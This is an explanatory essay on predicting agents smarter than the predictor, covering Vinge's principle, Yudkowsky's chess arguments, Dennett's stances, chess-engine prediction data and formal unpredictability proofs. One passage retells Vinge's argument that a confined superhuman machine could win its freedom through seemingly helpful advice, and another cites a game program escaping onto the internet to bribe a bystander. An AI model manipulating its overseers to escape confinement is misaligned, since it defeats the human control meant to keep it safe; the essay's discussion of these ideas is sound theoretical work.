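# Predicting the behaviour of agents smarter than the predictor

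## What does it mean to predict an agent smarter than oneself?

Predicting an agent smarter than oneself is a problem in philosophy and artificial intelligence (AI) research, and the usual example is chess. An amateur playing Stockfish, a free chess program far stronger than any human player, can predict with near certainty that Stockfish will win, but not what its next move will be. This difference matters outside chess because some researchers expect machines that outdo people at nearly everything, and anyone making predictions about them has to know which kinds of prediction a less able mind can make.

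"Predict" can mean several things. The predictor, meaning the person or system that makes the forecast, may try to name an agent's next action, such as a chess engine's next move. A more ambitious goal is to predict the trajectory, the full sequence of actions the agent takes, which in a long game means dozens of moves that each depend on the opponent's replies. The predictor may instead forecast only the final state, meaning the condition of the world, in coarse terms, once the agent has acted. "White has won" describes a final state, and a huge number of different arrangements of the pieces fit it. The predictor may also forecast statistical regularities across many cases, such as how often the engine opens with its king's pawn or how many games in a hundred it wins against club players. Someone with records of past games could estimate those without knowing how the pieces move.

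A weak chess player can predict something even about a champion's next move. In *Expected Creative Surprises*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) says he plays about two games a year and lists what he could still guess about Garry Kasparov, the former world champion. At the start of a game, Kasparov is more likely to advance his king's pawn two squares than his king's knight's pawn. He will not make a move that lets Yudkowsky checkmate him on the next turn. He will probably not leave his queen open to capture, though Yudkowsky could be badly surprised, since a champion may see a reason to give up the queen that a weak player misses.

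A predictor can also put a probability on every legal move. The predictor is calibrated if these probabilities match how often the predicted moves happen, but calibration alone is easy to achieve. If Kasparov has 37 legal moves, a predictor who gives each a 1 in 37 chance is perfectly calibrated but has learned nothing about which one he will choose.

A forecast of the final state is vaguer than a forecast of a move, but it still has content because it can turn out wrong. In the companion post *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves, so he would predict the same move for either man, the best one he could find himself. His belief that Kasparov is the better player affects only the probability he gives to final positions in which Kasparov has won, relative to draws and wins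 for Mr. G.

That forecast depends on Kasparov trying to win. An agent is goal-directed if it chooses actions for their expected effect on some outcome and corrects course when something interferes. Stockfish fits this definition because, after an unexpectedly strong reply, it searches again from the new position for the best result it can still get. The definition doesn't require feelings or awareness.

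The forecast also depends on Kasparov being the stronger player, and "stronger" or "smarter" only makes sense relative to a domain. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov in their 1997 rematch, was better at chess than its programmers but could do nothing else. Some domains are too simple for superior skill to help. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an article in an online reference work on AI theory, gives the example of tic-tac-toe, where even a perfect player can only draw against a human who knows the game. The article also describes an AI that is less competent than people overall but still unpredictable to them, because it searches among options that people handle badly. So a failure to predict a system is weak evidence that it is smarter. Superintelligence is the extreme case, an AI much more capable than any human at essentially all cognitive tasks.

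### Vinge's principle

Anyone who could predict exactly what a smarter agent will do in a domain could act as well as that agent in it. This is Vinge's principle, named after the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. For example, a person who could predict Deep Blue's move in any position could play those moves and be as good at chess as Deep Blue. Deep Blue's programmers were much worse at chess than their machine, so they could not predict its moves.

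Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits the argument to domains too complicated for perfect play. In tic-tac-toe, a person may already know the best move, so a smarter opponent can't be unpredictable by playing better. A reader's comment under the article objects that, with enough paper, a person could carry out Deep Blue's computations by hand and get every move right. This is true in principle, but that person would also be playing chess as well as Deep Blue, though too slowly to finish a single game, so predicting its moves would still require playing as well as it does. The comment does show that the principle compares minds working with similar time and tools, which is why the article includes the words "without machine aid".

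The converse does not hold, because a player could be as good as Kasparov without being able to predict his moves. Equally strong grandmasters often surprise each other. Yudkowsky remarks that exact prediction would require reproducing the opponent's mental processes, including their limitations and errors, which is a problem of psychology rather than chess.

The principle concerns exact prediction of actions. It does not cover how accurate an inexact forecast might be, or whether the results of those actions can be predicted. It is also an informal argument, and the published formal proofs of unpredictability need separate treatment.

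### From Vinge to Yudkowsky

The idea began as a difficulty in writing fiction. In March 1966 the magazine *Analog* printed Vinge's story "Bookworm, Run!". He thought the important story would have been a sequel about the first human with amplified intelligence, but he never wrote it. In his 1987 collection *True Names and Other Dangers* he recalled that he had once tried something similar, and that *Analog*'s editor, John Campbell, sent it back with a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Ordinary extrapolation of technology had led Vinge to a character whose thoughts he could not supply. He came to expect that history would reach the same point, where extrapolation would break down, and he began calling that point a singularity. His online list of his nonfiction, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, gives a 1983 opinion piece in the magazine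 *Omni* as his first attempt at the subject in print.

Vinge gave the full statement ten years later, at a NASA-sponsored symposium. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He borrowed the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 definition of an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Once such minds exist, Vinge wrote, "our models must be discarded". He said science-fiction writers had been the first to feel this limit, as "an opaque wall across the future". In a 1995 interview with *Wired* (kept in Elon University's database of predictions), he went further, saying that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point".

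Vinge's 1993 essay describes the opaque wall, but it also argues that a superhuman machine could escape confinement. He asks the reader to imagine being confined to a house, with limited data access to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly. He had "little doubt" that over some years of your own time you could come up with helpful advice that would incidentally set you free. He does not say what the advice would be, and by his own account of superhuman minds he could hardly be expected to. He predicts the final state, escape, without knowing the trajectory that leads to it.

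That essay mentions chess briefly, in a suggestion that tournaments should admit teams of humans and computers. The Deep Blue argument is in *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007), a short piece Yudkowsky wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. He sorted talk of the singularity into three camps and named Vinge as the advocate of the "Event Horizon" school. In Yudkowsky's wording, that school's strong claim is that to know where Deep Blue would play, you must play at Deep Blue's level, so the future after the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence is "absolutely unpredictable". Yudkowsky put himself in a different camp, which expects machines to improve their own intelligence in a runaway process, and he observed that the strong claims of the three camps tend to contradict one another.

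In posts from 2008, Yudkowsky accepted Vinge's principle, that one cannot predict exactly what a smarter agent will do, but argued that one may still be able to predict the outcome. A player who cannot predict a stronger opponent's moves can still predict that the opponent will win. Yudkowsky also claimed that as the opponent gets better, the player becomes less sure of the moves and more sure of the result. When a superior player makes a move that Yudkowsky had thought very unlikely, he concludes that the other player has seen something he missed, and he becomes surer of losing rather than doubting his forecast. This combination of less confidence about an agent's actions and more confidence about their result, because the agent is more capable, is called Vingean uncertainty.

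Yudkowsky's chess example seems to me a decisive reply to the claim that nothing can be known about a smarter mind, since one counterexample is enough to refute a claim that strong. It is a weaker reply to Vinge's main worry. Yudkowsky says he can predict the outcome of Kasparov's game because he knows and understands Kasparov's goals. The rules of chess also define winning and confine the contest to sixty-four squares. Vinge was writing about a whole civilisation after the arrival of minds whose aims he did not claim to know.

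### Dennett's three stances

Decades before Yudkowsky's posts, philosophers had developed an account of predicting a system from its goals, also using a chess computer as the example. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) distinguished three strategies, which he called stances, that an opponent might use to predict the computer's moves.

From the physical stance, the predictor uses the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. One could in principle trace the energy of each key press through the circuits until the machine printed its reply. Dennett thought this would work but would be pointless, because the number of variables would overwhelm anybody. The physical stance is useful when something goes wrong. For example, a person who sees that the computer is unplugged can predict its behaviour very well.

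From the design stance, the predictor ignores the physical details and relies on knowledge of how the machine is supposed to function. Someone who knows a chess computer's program can work out its response to any move by following the instructions, provided nothing malfunctions. People take the same stance toward alarm clocks, usually without knowing what is inside them. But Dennett wrote that the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way.

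That leaves the intentional stance, in which the predictor treats the machine as a rational agent and works out the most rational move given its goals (checkmate, winning pieces, defence), the rules, and the information it has. That information may include facts about the opponent, such as an inability to see four moves ahead or a weakness for exchanging knights and bishops. The predictor then expects the machine to make that move. This is riskier than the design stance because it assumes that the machine works as its designers intended and also that the design is good.

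Dennett thought that doubts about whether the computer really has beliefs and desires were misplaced in this setting, because the calculation and the prediction are the same whether one speaks of its beliefs or of its information store. The test is whether the intentional stance gives predictive power that nothing else gives. A later essay, *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981), considers a lectern that "wants" to stay at the centre of the civilised world and therefore stays put. The prediction comes true, but everyone already knew that the lectern would not move, so the talk of wants adds nothing. With a chess computer, the stance may be the only practical method of prediction.

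Dennett acknowledged that the method can fail because the predictor does not know what information and goals the machine has, because there is no single best move, or because "I simply am not so good as the computer is" at generating the best move. The last condition is very close to Vinge's principle, and Dennett described it thirty-seven years before Yudkowsky's posts. It was less pressing then because strong human players were still comfortably ahead of computers. Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, recalls playing thirty-two chess computers at the same time in Hamburg in 1985. Twelve years later he lost to Deep Blue, and today a person trying to predict Stockfish's moves is normally the weaker player. The intentional stance is therefore weakest at predicting the moves of the opponents for which the other two stances are least practical.

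The intentional stance does better with coarser questions. Dennett noted in 1981 that a typical chess position has very many legal moves but perhaps only half a dozen worth considering, so the stance can narrow the options even when it cannot identify the move. An amateur's shortlist may still leave out the best move, such as a queen sacrifice. Nobody can predict a stock trader's exact purchases or the exact words of a politician's speech, but one can be very confident that a particular trader will not buy utilities today, or that a particular politician will side with the unions. Dennett counted the lack of detail as a strength, because a forecast that does not depend on how something is done can hold across many different ways of doing it.

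His best illustration is a contest between a Martian and an Earthling. The Martian is a physicist of unlimited powers who predicts human bodies particle by particle and does not think of people as wanting anything. They watch Mrs. Gardner answer the telephone in her kitchen. The caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and she asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will stop in the drive within an hour and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating every turn of the journey, including how the car avoids a collision by slowing down at an intersection five miles away. The Earthling knows nothing about the intersection, so the Earthling's success looks like magic to the Martian.

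The driver in this story is no smarter than the Earthling who predicts him. Dennett showed that a person can predict an arrival without predicting the route. Yudkowsky made the further claim that a gap in ability can make the arrival more certain while making the route harder to guess.

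## How can the outcome be predictable when the moves are not?

Yudkowsky used a thought experiment to argue that an observer can be unsure of every move in a chess game and still be more sure of the result, even though the moves determine the result. The experiment compares two opponents, Deep Blue and RandomBlue. RandomBlue is an imaginary program that chooses its moves according to the observer's own guesses about what Deep Blue would play.

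### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Suppose that in each position the observer assigns a probability to every move Deep Blue could make, such as 40% for a capture, 25% for a rook move, and 1% for a pawn push that looks like a blunder. RandomBlue picks its move at random with those probabilities, so it makes the capture 40% of the time and the pawn push 1% of the time. In every position, the observer has the same expectations about RandomBlue's next move as about Deep Blue's, but expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue.

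RandomBlue should be weaker than the observer, because the observer would always make the capture, which looks best, while RandomBlue makes it only 40% of the time and otherwise plays a move the observer thinks is worse. Yudkowsky first told the story in 2008 with Kasparov in place of Deep Blue. He expected to beat the randomised Kasparov easily and to have no chance against the real one.

If Deep Blue plays the 1% pawn push, the move probably has a strength the observer missed, because Deep Blue makes a move only if its search scored that move above all the others. RandomBlue picks its moves by lottery, so the same push from RandomBlue shows only that the lottery produced an unlikely result, and the move is probably as bad as it looked.

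Suppose a game comes down to ten decisions, each between two moves, one of which keeps a winning position while the other loses at once. The observer can't calculate deeply enough to tell them apart, so gives each move a 50% probability. Deep Blue does the calculation and gets all ten right. RandomBlue tosses a coin each time, so its probability of getting through all ten is 1/2^10, or about one in a thousand. The observer gives the same probabilities for both opponents, and they are calibrated in both cases because half of the moves given 50% are played.

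This could not happen to an observer with logical omniscience, the idealised ability to know every consequence of what one already believes. Chess has no hidden information, so the rules and the position determine which of the two moves wins. A logically omniscient observer would assign the winning move a probability of 100%. RandomBlue, choosing its moves from those probabilities, would then play just like Deep Blue.

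The same point holds for full-length games. The probability of a complete sequence of moves is the product of the probabilities of the moves in it, each taken given the moves before it:

P(game) = P(m₁) × P(m₂ | m₁) × … × P(mₙ | m₁, …, mₙ₋₁)

If the observer's own replies are fixed, the probability of a game is the product of the probabilities the observer assigns to Deep Blue's moves in it. Adding up these products for every possible game that Deep Blue wins would give the probability that it wins. The total would be the same for RandomBlue, because every number in the calculation is the same. No real observer can do this calculation. The observer believes Deep Blue will win because of its record and because it searches for wins. That belief conflicts with what the move probabilities imply, so the observer's beliefs are, strictly speaking, inconsistent. They are still reasonable for someone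 with limited time to think, and the belief about the result is the better guide to what will happen.

A similar pattern can arise in games with hidden information, even if the observer is logically omniscient and so knows everything that follows from the facts they have. A poker opponent who has secretly seen the observer's cards may bet unpredictably and still win reliably. The observer in poker lacks a fact about the world, whereas the observer in chess has all the facts but can't work out all their consequences.

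How far RandomBlue falls short of Deep Blue also depends on who supplies the probabilities. If Kasparov wrote down the probabilities for his own moves, he would give dreadful moves almost no chance, and a player that drew its moves at random from those probabilities would be strong. The gap between an agent and its randomised copy therefore depends on the observer's ignorance as well as the agent's skill.

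### Forty moves and one result

Chess ratings make it possible to put numbers on both forecasts. In the Elo system, which chess federations use, the expected score of the stronger player is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

where D is the rating gap, a win counts as one point and a draw as half. Every extra 400 points multiplies the ratio between the two players' expected scores by ten. Equal players each expect 0.5. A gap of 100 points gives the stronger one 0.64, a gap of 400 gives 0.91, and a gap of 800 gives 0.99. An expected score of 0.99 could mean 99 wins and one loss in a hundred games, or 98 wins and two draws.

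Suppose the weaker player tries to guess the stronger player's moves and is right half the time. The chance of guessing forty in a row is 0.5^40, or about one in a trillion, even if the weaker player gets to see the actual position before each guess. The same player can still be 99% sure of the result.

The figure of one half was an assumption, but researchers have measured how often people and engines choose the same move. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) compared the moves people played on Lichess, an online chess site, with those chosen in the same positions by fifteen versions of the engine Stockfish. The versions differed in how many moves deep they could search, and they matched the human move between 33% and 41% of the time. The deepest version matched most often, agreeing with players rated about 1900 in 41% of positions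 and with players rated about 1100 roughly five percentage points less often.

These figures measure how often Stockfish and the players chose the same move, so they also estimate how well people would predict Stockfish by naming the best move they could find. At 41%, the chance of forty correct guesses in a row falls to about one in 3 × 10^15. The estimate is rough, because nobody asked the players to predict an engine and even the deepest version searched much less than Stockfish can. The figures also exclude opening moves, which many players know by heart, and moves made with under thirty seconds left.

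Grandmasters can find it hard to predict a chess program's moves in positions chosen to be unfamiliar. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), four grandmasters tried puzzles built around ideas from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Before studying its solutions, they found its move in 0%, 25%, 33% and 38% of the puzzles. Afterwards, they scored between 42% and 58%. They often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another.

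Prediction is only somewhat easier when the predictor is the stronger party. McIlroy-Young and colleagues also built Maia, a neural network that learns from human games to choose the move a person would make, and its best version matched 52.9% of moves. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, report that a successor, Maia-3, matched 57.1% on a test set where the original Maia matched 51.6%, a gain of five and a half points in six years. Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, argue that the maximum possible accuracy is far below 100%, because even the same player won't always make the same move in the same position.

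| Comparison | Same move | Chance of forty matches in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed rate | 50% | 1 in 10^12 |
| Players rated about 1900 and Stockfish (McIlroy-Young and colleagues) | 41% | 1 in 3 × 10^15 |
| Stockfish and Leela, another strong engine (McIlroy-Young and colleagues) | 47% | 1 in 10^13 |
| Maia-3 and human players (Monroe and colleagues) | 57.1% | 1 in 5 × 10^9 |

The last column is calculated as if every move were equally hard to guess. Real games mix forced recaptures with positions where almost anything is possible, which usually makes a perfect run even rarer. If half the moves were certain and the predictor guessed the rest 14% of the time, the average would still be 57%, but forty correct guesses in a row would happen about once in 10^17 games. A game with a long series of forced moves would be an exception.

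Playing strength was a poor substitute for a model of the player. Stockfish would beat nearly everyone in the Lichess data, but it predicted their moves less accurately than Maia. When McIlroy-Young and colleagues added look-ahead search to Maia, as in a strong engine, its accuracy dropped by five to ten points. This fits the earlier point that being as good as an agent is not enough to predict it.

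The same data are some evidence against Yudkowsky's claim that an agent's moves become harder to predict as it becomes more capable. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's method, has versions ranging from nearly random to extremely strong. The weakest version in the study matched human moves at most 26% of the time, and the strongest reached 46%. Stockfish's highest match rate rose from 35% at a search depth of five to 41% at fifteen, although it was 39% at a depth of one. People were more likely to agree with the better engines, which makes sense because people are looking for good moves too, whereas a bad engine's mistakes are peculiar to it.

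Superior skill also doesn't explain most of the difficulty of guessing a move. A version of Maia that imitates players rated about 1100 chose the same move as the deepest Stockfish 42% of the time, nearly as often as Leela did (47%). Many positions have several good moves, so two excellent players can easily pick different ones. All the models predicted human moves more accurately when one move was clearly better than the rest.

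The evidence better fits a narrower version of Yudkowsky's claim, in which extra skill past a certain point makes the result of a game easier to predict but hardly changes how predictable the moves are. Stockfish matched human moves at almost identical rates at depths of eleven, thirteen and fifteen, even though the deeper versions were considerably stronger players. This is enough for the argument that one can predict the result of a game without predicting the moves that lead to it.

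The result becomes predictable because small advantages add up. apriiori's *as if chess moves could ever have an objective quality* (2025) quotes a story, *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, in which a character describes an Elo gap as a summary of many small differences in skill. These differences mostly favour the stronger player in the positions that come up in practice.

Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, measured the size of human errors by scoring moves from Lichess games with Stockfish. Compared with the engine's best choice, players with plenty of time lost an average of 0.6 pawns per move, and players with less than 5% of their time left lost 1.36. Forty moves at the lower rate would add up to 24 pawns, more than the value of two queens. The total in a typical game is smaller, because a few terrible blunders raise the average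 and players keep making errors after the game is lost. But an opponent that rarely errs can still win by exploiting whichever mistakes occur, without anyone needing to know in advance which ones they will be.

Most of the certainty about a game's result comes from the difference in skill between the players. Dziwniel and Lu trained a model that uses the players' clocks as well as the board. It correctly predicted 56.2% of human moves and only 64.9% of game results, choosing between a win, a draw and a loss. Tang and colleagues note that games between players of similar strength vastly outnumber uneven ones online. When players are evenly matched, the result is only a little easier to predict than the next move, even for a model that makes many of its forecasts partway through the game.

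### Measuring the size of the target

"Deep Blue will win" is a vague forecast, and one may ask how much information it contains. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) offers a way to measure how small a target an agent has hit. List the possible outcomes and rank them by the agent's preferences. Let N be the total number of outcomes and n the number that are at least as good, for the agent, as the one it reached. The optimisation, measured in bits, is

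log₂(N/n)

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of reaching the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the result counts as log₂(8/2) = 2 bits of optimisation. Each further bit halves the share of outcomes at least as good as the one reached, so a one-in-a-million result counts as about twenty bits.

In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't guess any of the turns, but he can predict where the car will stop. If the route has twenty junctions with three choices at each, there are about 3.5 billion possible sequences of turns. If the car could stop at any of 65,536 places in the city, identifying the airport as the destination gives sixteen bits of information. A description of the final state can therefore be very informative while leaving out almost everything about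 the route.

The number of bits depends on what would have happened otherwise. Counting outcomes treats them all as equally likely, which they rarely are. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* therefore includes a default distribution, which gives the probabilities of the outcomes if the agent does nothing or takes some standard action. In a chess game without draws, a win is worth one bit if the default chance of winning is even, and 6.6 bits if it is a weak player's one-in-a-hundred chance.

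Readers of *Measuring Optimization Power* raised other problems. The measure doesn't count attempts, so someone who tries a million random combinations on a lock gets the same credit as someone who works out the combination. It also doesn't separate intelligence from wealth and power, which also let people reach unlikely goals. One reader pointed out that a ten-bit result could be evidence against the presence of an optimiser, if any optimiser worth considering would have achieved at least a hundred bits. Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can calculate exact figures for most real problems.

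The measure describes only the target. To judge whether the agent will hit it, a predictor needs the agent's record or other evidence of its skill.

### The comparison with markets

An amateur facing Stockfish is like an ordinary trader in a busy stock market. If public information gave good reason to think that a share would rise 10% next month, traders would buy it today, and its price would rise until the predictable gain disappeared. The remaining price changes are mostly responses to news that has not yet arrived.

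Economists have several versions of this idea, and Econlib's *Efficient Capital Markets* traces the standard classification to a 1970 paper by Eugene Fama. According to the weak form, past returns cannot be used to predict future ones, but investors can still expect some gain as compensation for risk. An investor can therefore expect shares to rise over the long run while having no idea what they will do tomorrow.

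Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* extends the idea from prices to agents. An agent is efficient relative to an observer, within a domain, if it never makes a real error that the observer could systematically predict. A share price may be wrong, but an ordinary trader cannot reliably tell beforehand which prices are too high or too low. Likewise, an ordinary chess player should not expect to find mistakes in a modern program's play. If the program passes up a move that looks excellent, either its own move is better than it appears or the move it passed up has a flaw.

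The efficiency is relative, though. The article excludes a grandmaster with hours to think, who may well find a better move than the program's.

The comparison fails for steering, because a market price is an estimate and a market does not choose among plans to reach a result. Arbital points out that nobody knows how to spend a hundred million dollars to set up a market that would design a nuclear power plant better than any design a human could propose. A trader who expects not to beat the market predicts that they will fail to find errors, while a player who expects to lose to Stockfish also predicts that Stockfish will bring about a particular result. Share prices provide no evidence for that second prediction.

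### Melting ice and pinball

Many things without goals also have a predictable end and unpredictable steps. An ice cube in a warm room will melt, although nobody can say where any one molecule will go (Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use this example in their book on superintelligence). Chemicals in a sealed flask settle into an equilibrium, and a chemist can calculate their final proportions without tracking individual collisions. No one can tell which atoms in a radioactive sample will decay next, but about half will have decayed after one half-life. With 10^20 atoms, the number remaining will typically differ from half by about one part in ten billion.

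One early reader of Yudkowsky's posts found his examples unimpressive because an unpredictable path can lead to a predictable outcome without any intelligence, through gravity alone. The path of a pinball off the bumpers is nearly impossible to calculate, but everyone knows that the ball will end up in the hole at the bottom.

The objection refutes the claim that a predictable end is itself a sign of intelligence, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of prediction work in the same way. The RandomBlue procedure, which replaces each step of a process with a random draw from the observer's probabilities for that step, shows the difference. A pinball that goes left or right at random at each bumper still loses height and ends in the hole. Atoms that decay at random at the known rate still leave half the sample after one half-life. In both cases, the observer can work out the end from the probabilities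 of the steps with a short calculation. When Deep Blue's moves are replaced in the same way, a near-certain win becomes a loss, so the observer has to know what the moves are for to predict Deep Blue's result.

Agents also differ from simple physical systems in that they can work around obstacles. People replying to that reader pointed out that a fault in the machine can trap a pinball, and that water does not flow uphill a little in order to flow downhill a lot later. Hydrogen and oxygen can sit together in a flask for years at room temperature without a spark, although burning to form water would take them to a much lower energy. A driver who finds the road to the airport closed tries another route. A chess player may give up a queen, falling far behind on a simple count of the pieces, to force checkmate five moves later.

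Resistance to disturbance is not enough to identify a goal. Ice melts whether or not someone stirs the water, and a chemical mixture finds a new equilibrium when someone adds more of an ingredient. Under the stricter test in *Measuring Optimization Power*, it makes sense to explain a system by its goal when people can disturb it enough to ruin their predictions of its steps but can still predict a narrow final outcome, and when no simpler description does as well. A coin that always lands heads fails this test, as Dennett's lectern would, because saying what it wants adds nothing to the prediction. The pinball fails too, because "it rolls downhill" predicts the outcome just as well. The test depends on the observer's abilities as well as on the system. Yudkowsky accepts that a sufficiently powerful mind might predict people as if they were machinery, much as Dennett's Martian did.

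An agent does not have to be smarter than the predictor for its results to be predictable when its steps are not. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the temperature of the room but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people come in. If the heating came on at random instead, the room would get cold on the first freezing night. The RandomBlue procedure therefore groups the thermostat with Deep Blue, even though a thermostat is far simpler than anyone who uses it. Greater ability still matters, because a thermostat can do nothing about a broken boiler, while a more capable agent can get past more kinds of obstacle, including some that the predictor has not thought of.

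### When the final state can be predicted

Predicting a final state from an agent's goal depends on four conditions: the predictor knows the goal, the agent has a large enough advantage in capability, the agent has room to correct course, and the outcome is described coarsely.

Predicting that Stockfish will win depends on knowing its aim. If a programmer changed it to search for the quickest way to lose, it would be as skilful as before, but anyone who relied on its record would be confidently wrong about the result. In chess, the rules define winning, and the programmers have made the engine pursue it. Some writers argue that certain results are predictable even when the aim is unknown, but Stockfish's wins against people are not evidence for that.

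The capability margin is how far the agent's skill exceeds that of whatever opposes it, so the outcome can be predictable against one opponent and unpredictable against another. In Elo ratings, a 100-point lead gives an expected score of only 0.64, and it takes a lead of about 800 points to reach 0.99. The ratings also provide an estimate of the margin before the game starts. Without one, the forecast is circular, because one can always call the winner the more capable side afterwards. Few domains outside games have a measure as good as Elo ratings, and in some contests the more intelligent side loses despite a large margin.

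An agent has room to correct course when it has enough time, and enough different ways of succeeding, to recover from setbacks. A beginner can beat Stockfish from a position where every legal move Stockfish has allows immediate checkmate. A driver cannot reach the airport if the only bridge is closed. Length matters even in less extreme cases. A player who wins 60% of individual points will win a best-of-101 series about 98% of the time.

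The outcome must also be coarse, separating only results that the agent's aim ranks differently. Stockfish's search favours every winning position over a draw or a loss. The rules give no credit for keeping a particular rook, winning in a certain number of moves or giving checkmate with a certain piece, so knowing that Stockfish plays to win helps very little in predicting these details. Predicting them requires other evidence, such as records of how Stockfish's past games ended.

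## What do the proofs of unpredictability establish?

Vinge's principle is an informal argument, but since the 1960s philosophers, economists and computer scientists have published formal proofs that certain agents or programs are unpredictable. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists several of these proofs in a single table of limits on AI, but they rule out different things. Some concern an agent's next action, and others concern a coarse outcome, such as whether a program ever does harm. Only one of the proofs discussed here depends on the agent being smarter than the predictor.

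### Yampolskiy's proof by contradiction

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, claims in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) that nobody can "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions a smarter-than-human system will take to achieve its objectives, even if they know its final goals.

The proof is short. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

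The contradiction only arises if the person predicts every decision. Someone could predict 99 of every 100 decisions without contradiction, because the superintelligence could be superior because of the one they missed. Brcic and Yampolskiy accept that the proof does not rule out imperfect predictions that are good enough, and they ask how much predictability would be sufficient. In their table, they mark the proof as not rigorous and put a question mark over the definition of "superhuman".

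The proof also doesn't account for how long a prediction takes. A person might predict every decision correctly but far too late to keep up with the machine, as with working out Deep Blue's moves on paper. Those predictions could still help a developer who can keep the machine switched off until they are finished.

A much easier method is to run a copy. A copy of a deterministic program will produce the same outputs as the original if given the same inputs, so anyone who can run the copy can find out what the original will do without understanding why. This doesn't contradict Yampolskiy's definition, which compares the machine with a person working alone. But the copy needs the exact inputs the original will get, including other people's replies, and often nobody has those in advance. The test is also safe only if the copy can't affect anything outside the test.

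The proof has no exception for solved games such as tic-tac-toe, although Arbital's statement of Vinge's principle includes one. Chess is also solved for positions with seven or fewer pieces. Computers have tabulated the result of each one, so an amateur with those tables can list the moves that keep a win and expect Stockfish to choose one of them. The exception holds only while the agent is confined to the game, and Arbital gives the example of a tic-tac-toe program that gets onto the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent.

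With these exceptions set aside, Yampolskiy's proof is Vinge's principle argued by contradiction. It limits exact prediction of the whole trajectory by an unaided person, in a domain that nobody has solved. It doesn't limit prediction of the final state, and Yampolskiy doesn't claim that it does.

He cites the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld, who studied cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to simple rules. Some of these grids are thought to be computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to learn their exact later states is to run them step by step. Israeli and Goldenfeld found they could still predict the large-scale behaviour of some of these irreducible grids by ignoring small-scale details.

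Two of Yampolskiy's other claims go beyond what he proved. He suggests, as a rule of thumb, that the amount of surprise is proportional to the gap in intelligence between predictor and agent. The chess data don't fit this well, since people's moves matched those of strong versions of Leela more often than those of weak ones. He also concludes that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible. This doesn't follow, because an unpredictable agent can be safe if all the actions open to it are harmless. For example, a program that can only output legal chess moves is safe even though nobody can predict its moves. A system that can act freely in the world is much harder to make safe, but the reasons for this aren't in the proof.

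### An agent that defies the prediction

An agent may be hard to predict because it doesn't want to be predicted. The philosopher Michael Scriven gave the example of an insurer who refuses to cover a driver with a terrible record. The driver can tell that the insurer expects another accident, and may drive more carefully and prove the insurer wrong. Examples like this did not worry psychologists much, because they could keep their predictions secret. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), Scriven argued that secrecy isn't always enough, since the subject may be able to work out the prediction.

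In Scriven's argument, a predictor uses some information to forecast which of two or more options a chooser will take. The chooser knows that information and has the time and means to work out everything it implies about the choice. The chooser also wants to falsify the prediction, and values doing so more than the largest difference in value between the options. Suppose the options are worth 10 and 7, and falsifying the prediction is worth another 5. If the predictor expects the chooser to take the option worth 10, the chooser will take the other one, because 7 + 5 is more than 10.

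Now suppose the information implies that the chooser will take option A, and that this prediction is true. The chooser has the same information, so they work out that the predictor expects A and take something else. The prediction is then false, which contradicts the supposition. The information must therefore lead to a false prediction or to none.

The chooser can still defy the forecast if the predictor works out what the chooser will do and then predicts the opposite, which is a common proposal. The chooser can copy this step too, so it defies the final forecast however many times the predictor reverses it.

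The chooser need not be smarter than the predictor, as long as both have the same information and can do enough calculation. Scriven thought it would be simple to program a computer to try to falsify predictions. He also thought one could explain the choice exactly after it was made, so the result doesn't show that the choice had no cause.

Scriven was concerned with predicting the exact option, and he accepted that vaguer forecasts can succeed. If there are a hundred options, an outsider who knows which one the predictor expects can be sure that the chooser will avoid it, but knows almost nothing about which of the other ninety-nine the chooser will take. Vaguer forecasts can also fail, though. If the predictor says that the chooser will take one of the first fifty options 70% of the time, the chooser can choose to do so only 30% of the time.

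A forecast of the final state is much safer when the agent wants that state. If someone predicts that a chess champion will win, the champion can only prove them wrong by losing. A champion who enjoys surprising people might do that, but only if they valued the surprise more than the win. Scriven's condition is much easier to meet when the agent is choosing between two equally good moves, because it loses nothing by surprising the predictor. His argument therefore applies mainly to the trajectory, and to the final state only when the agent would rather defy the forecast than get the result.

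In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson replied that the argument depends on a hidden premise. A failed prediction shows that the choice was unpredictable in principle only if the predictor had enough time and computing power to finish the calculation, and the chooser needs enough to finish duplicating it. But how much each needs depends on how much calculation the other does.

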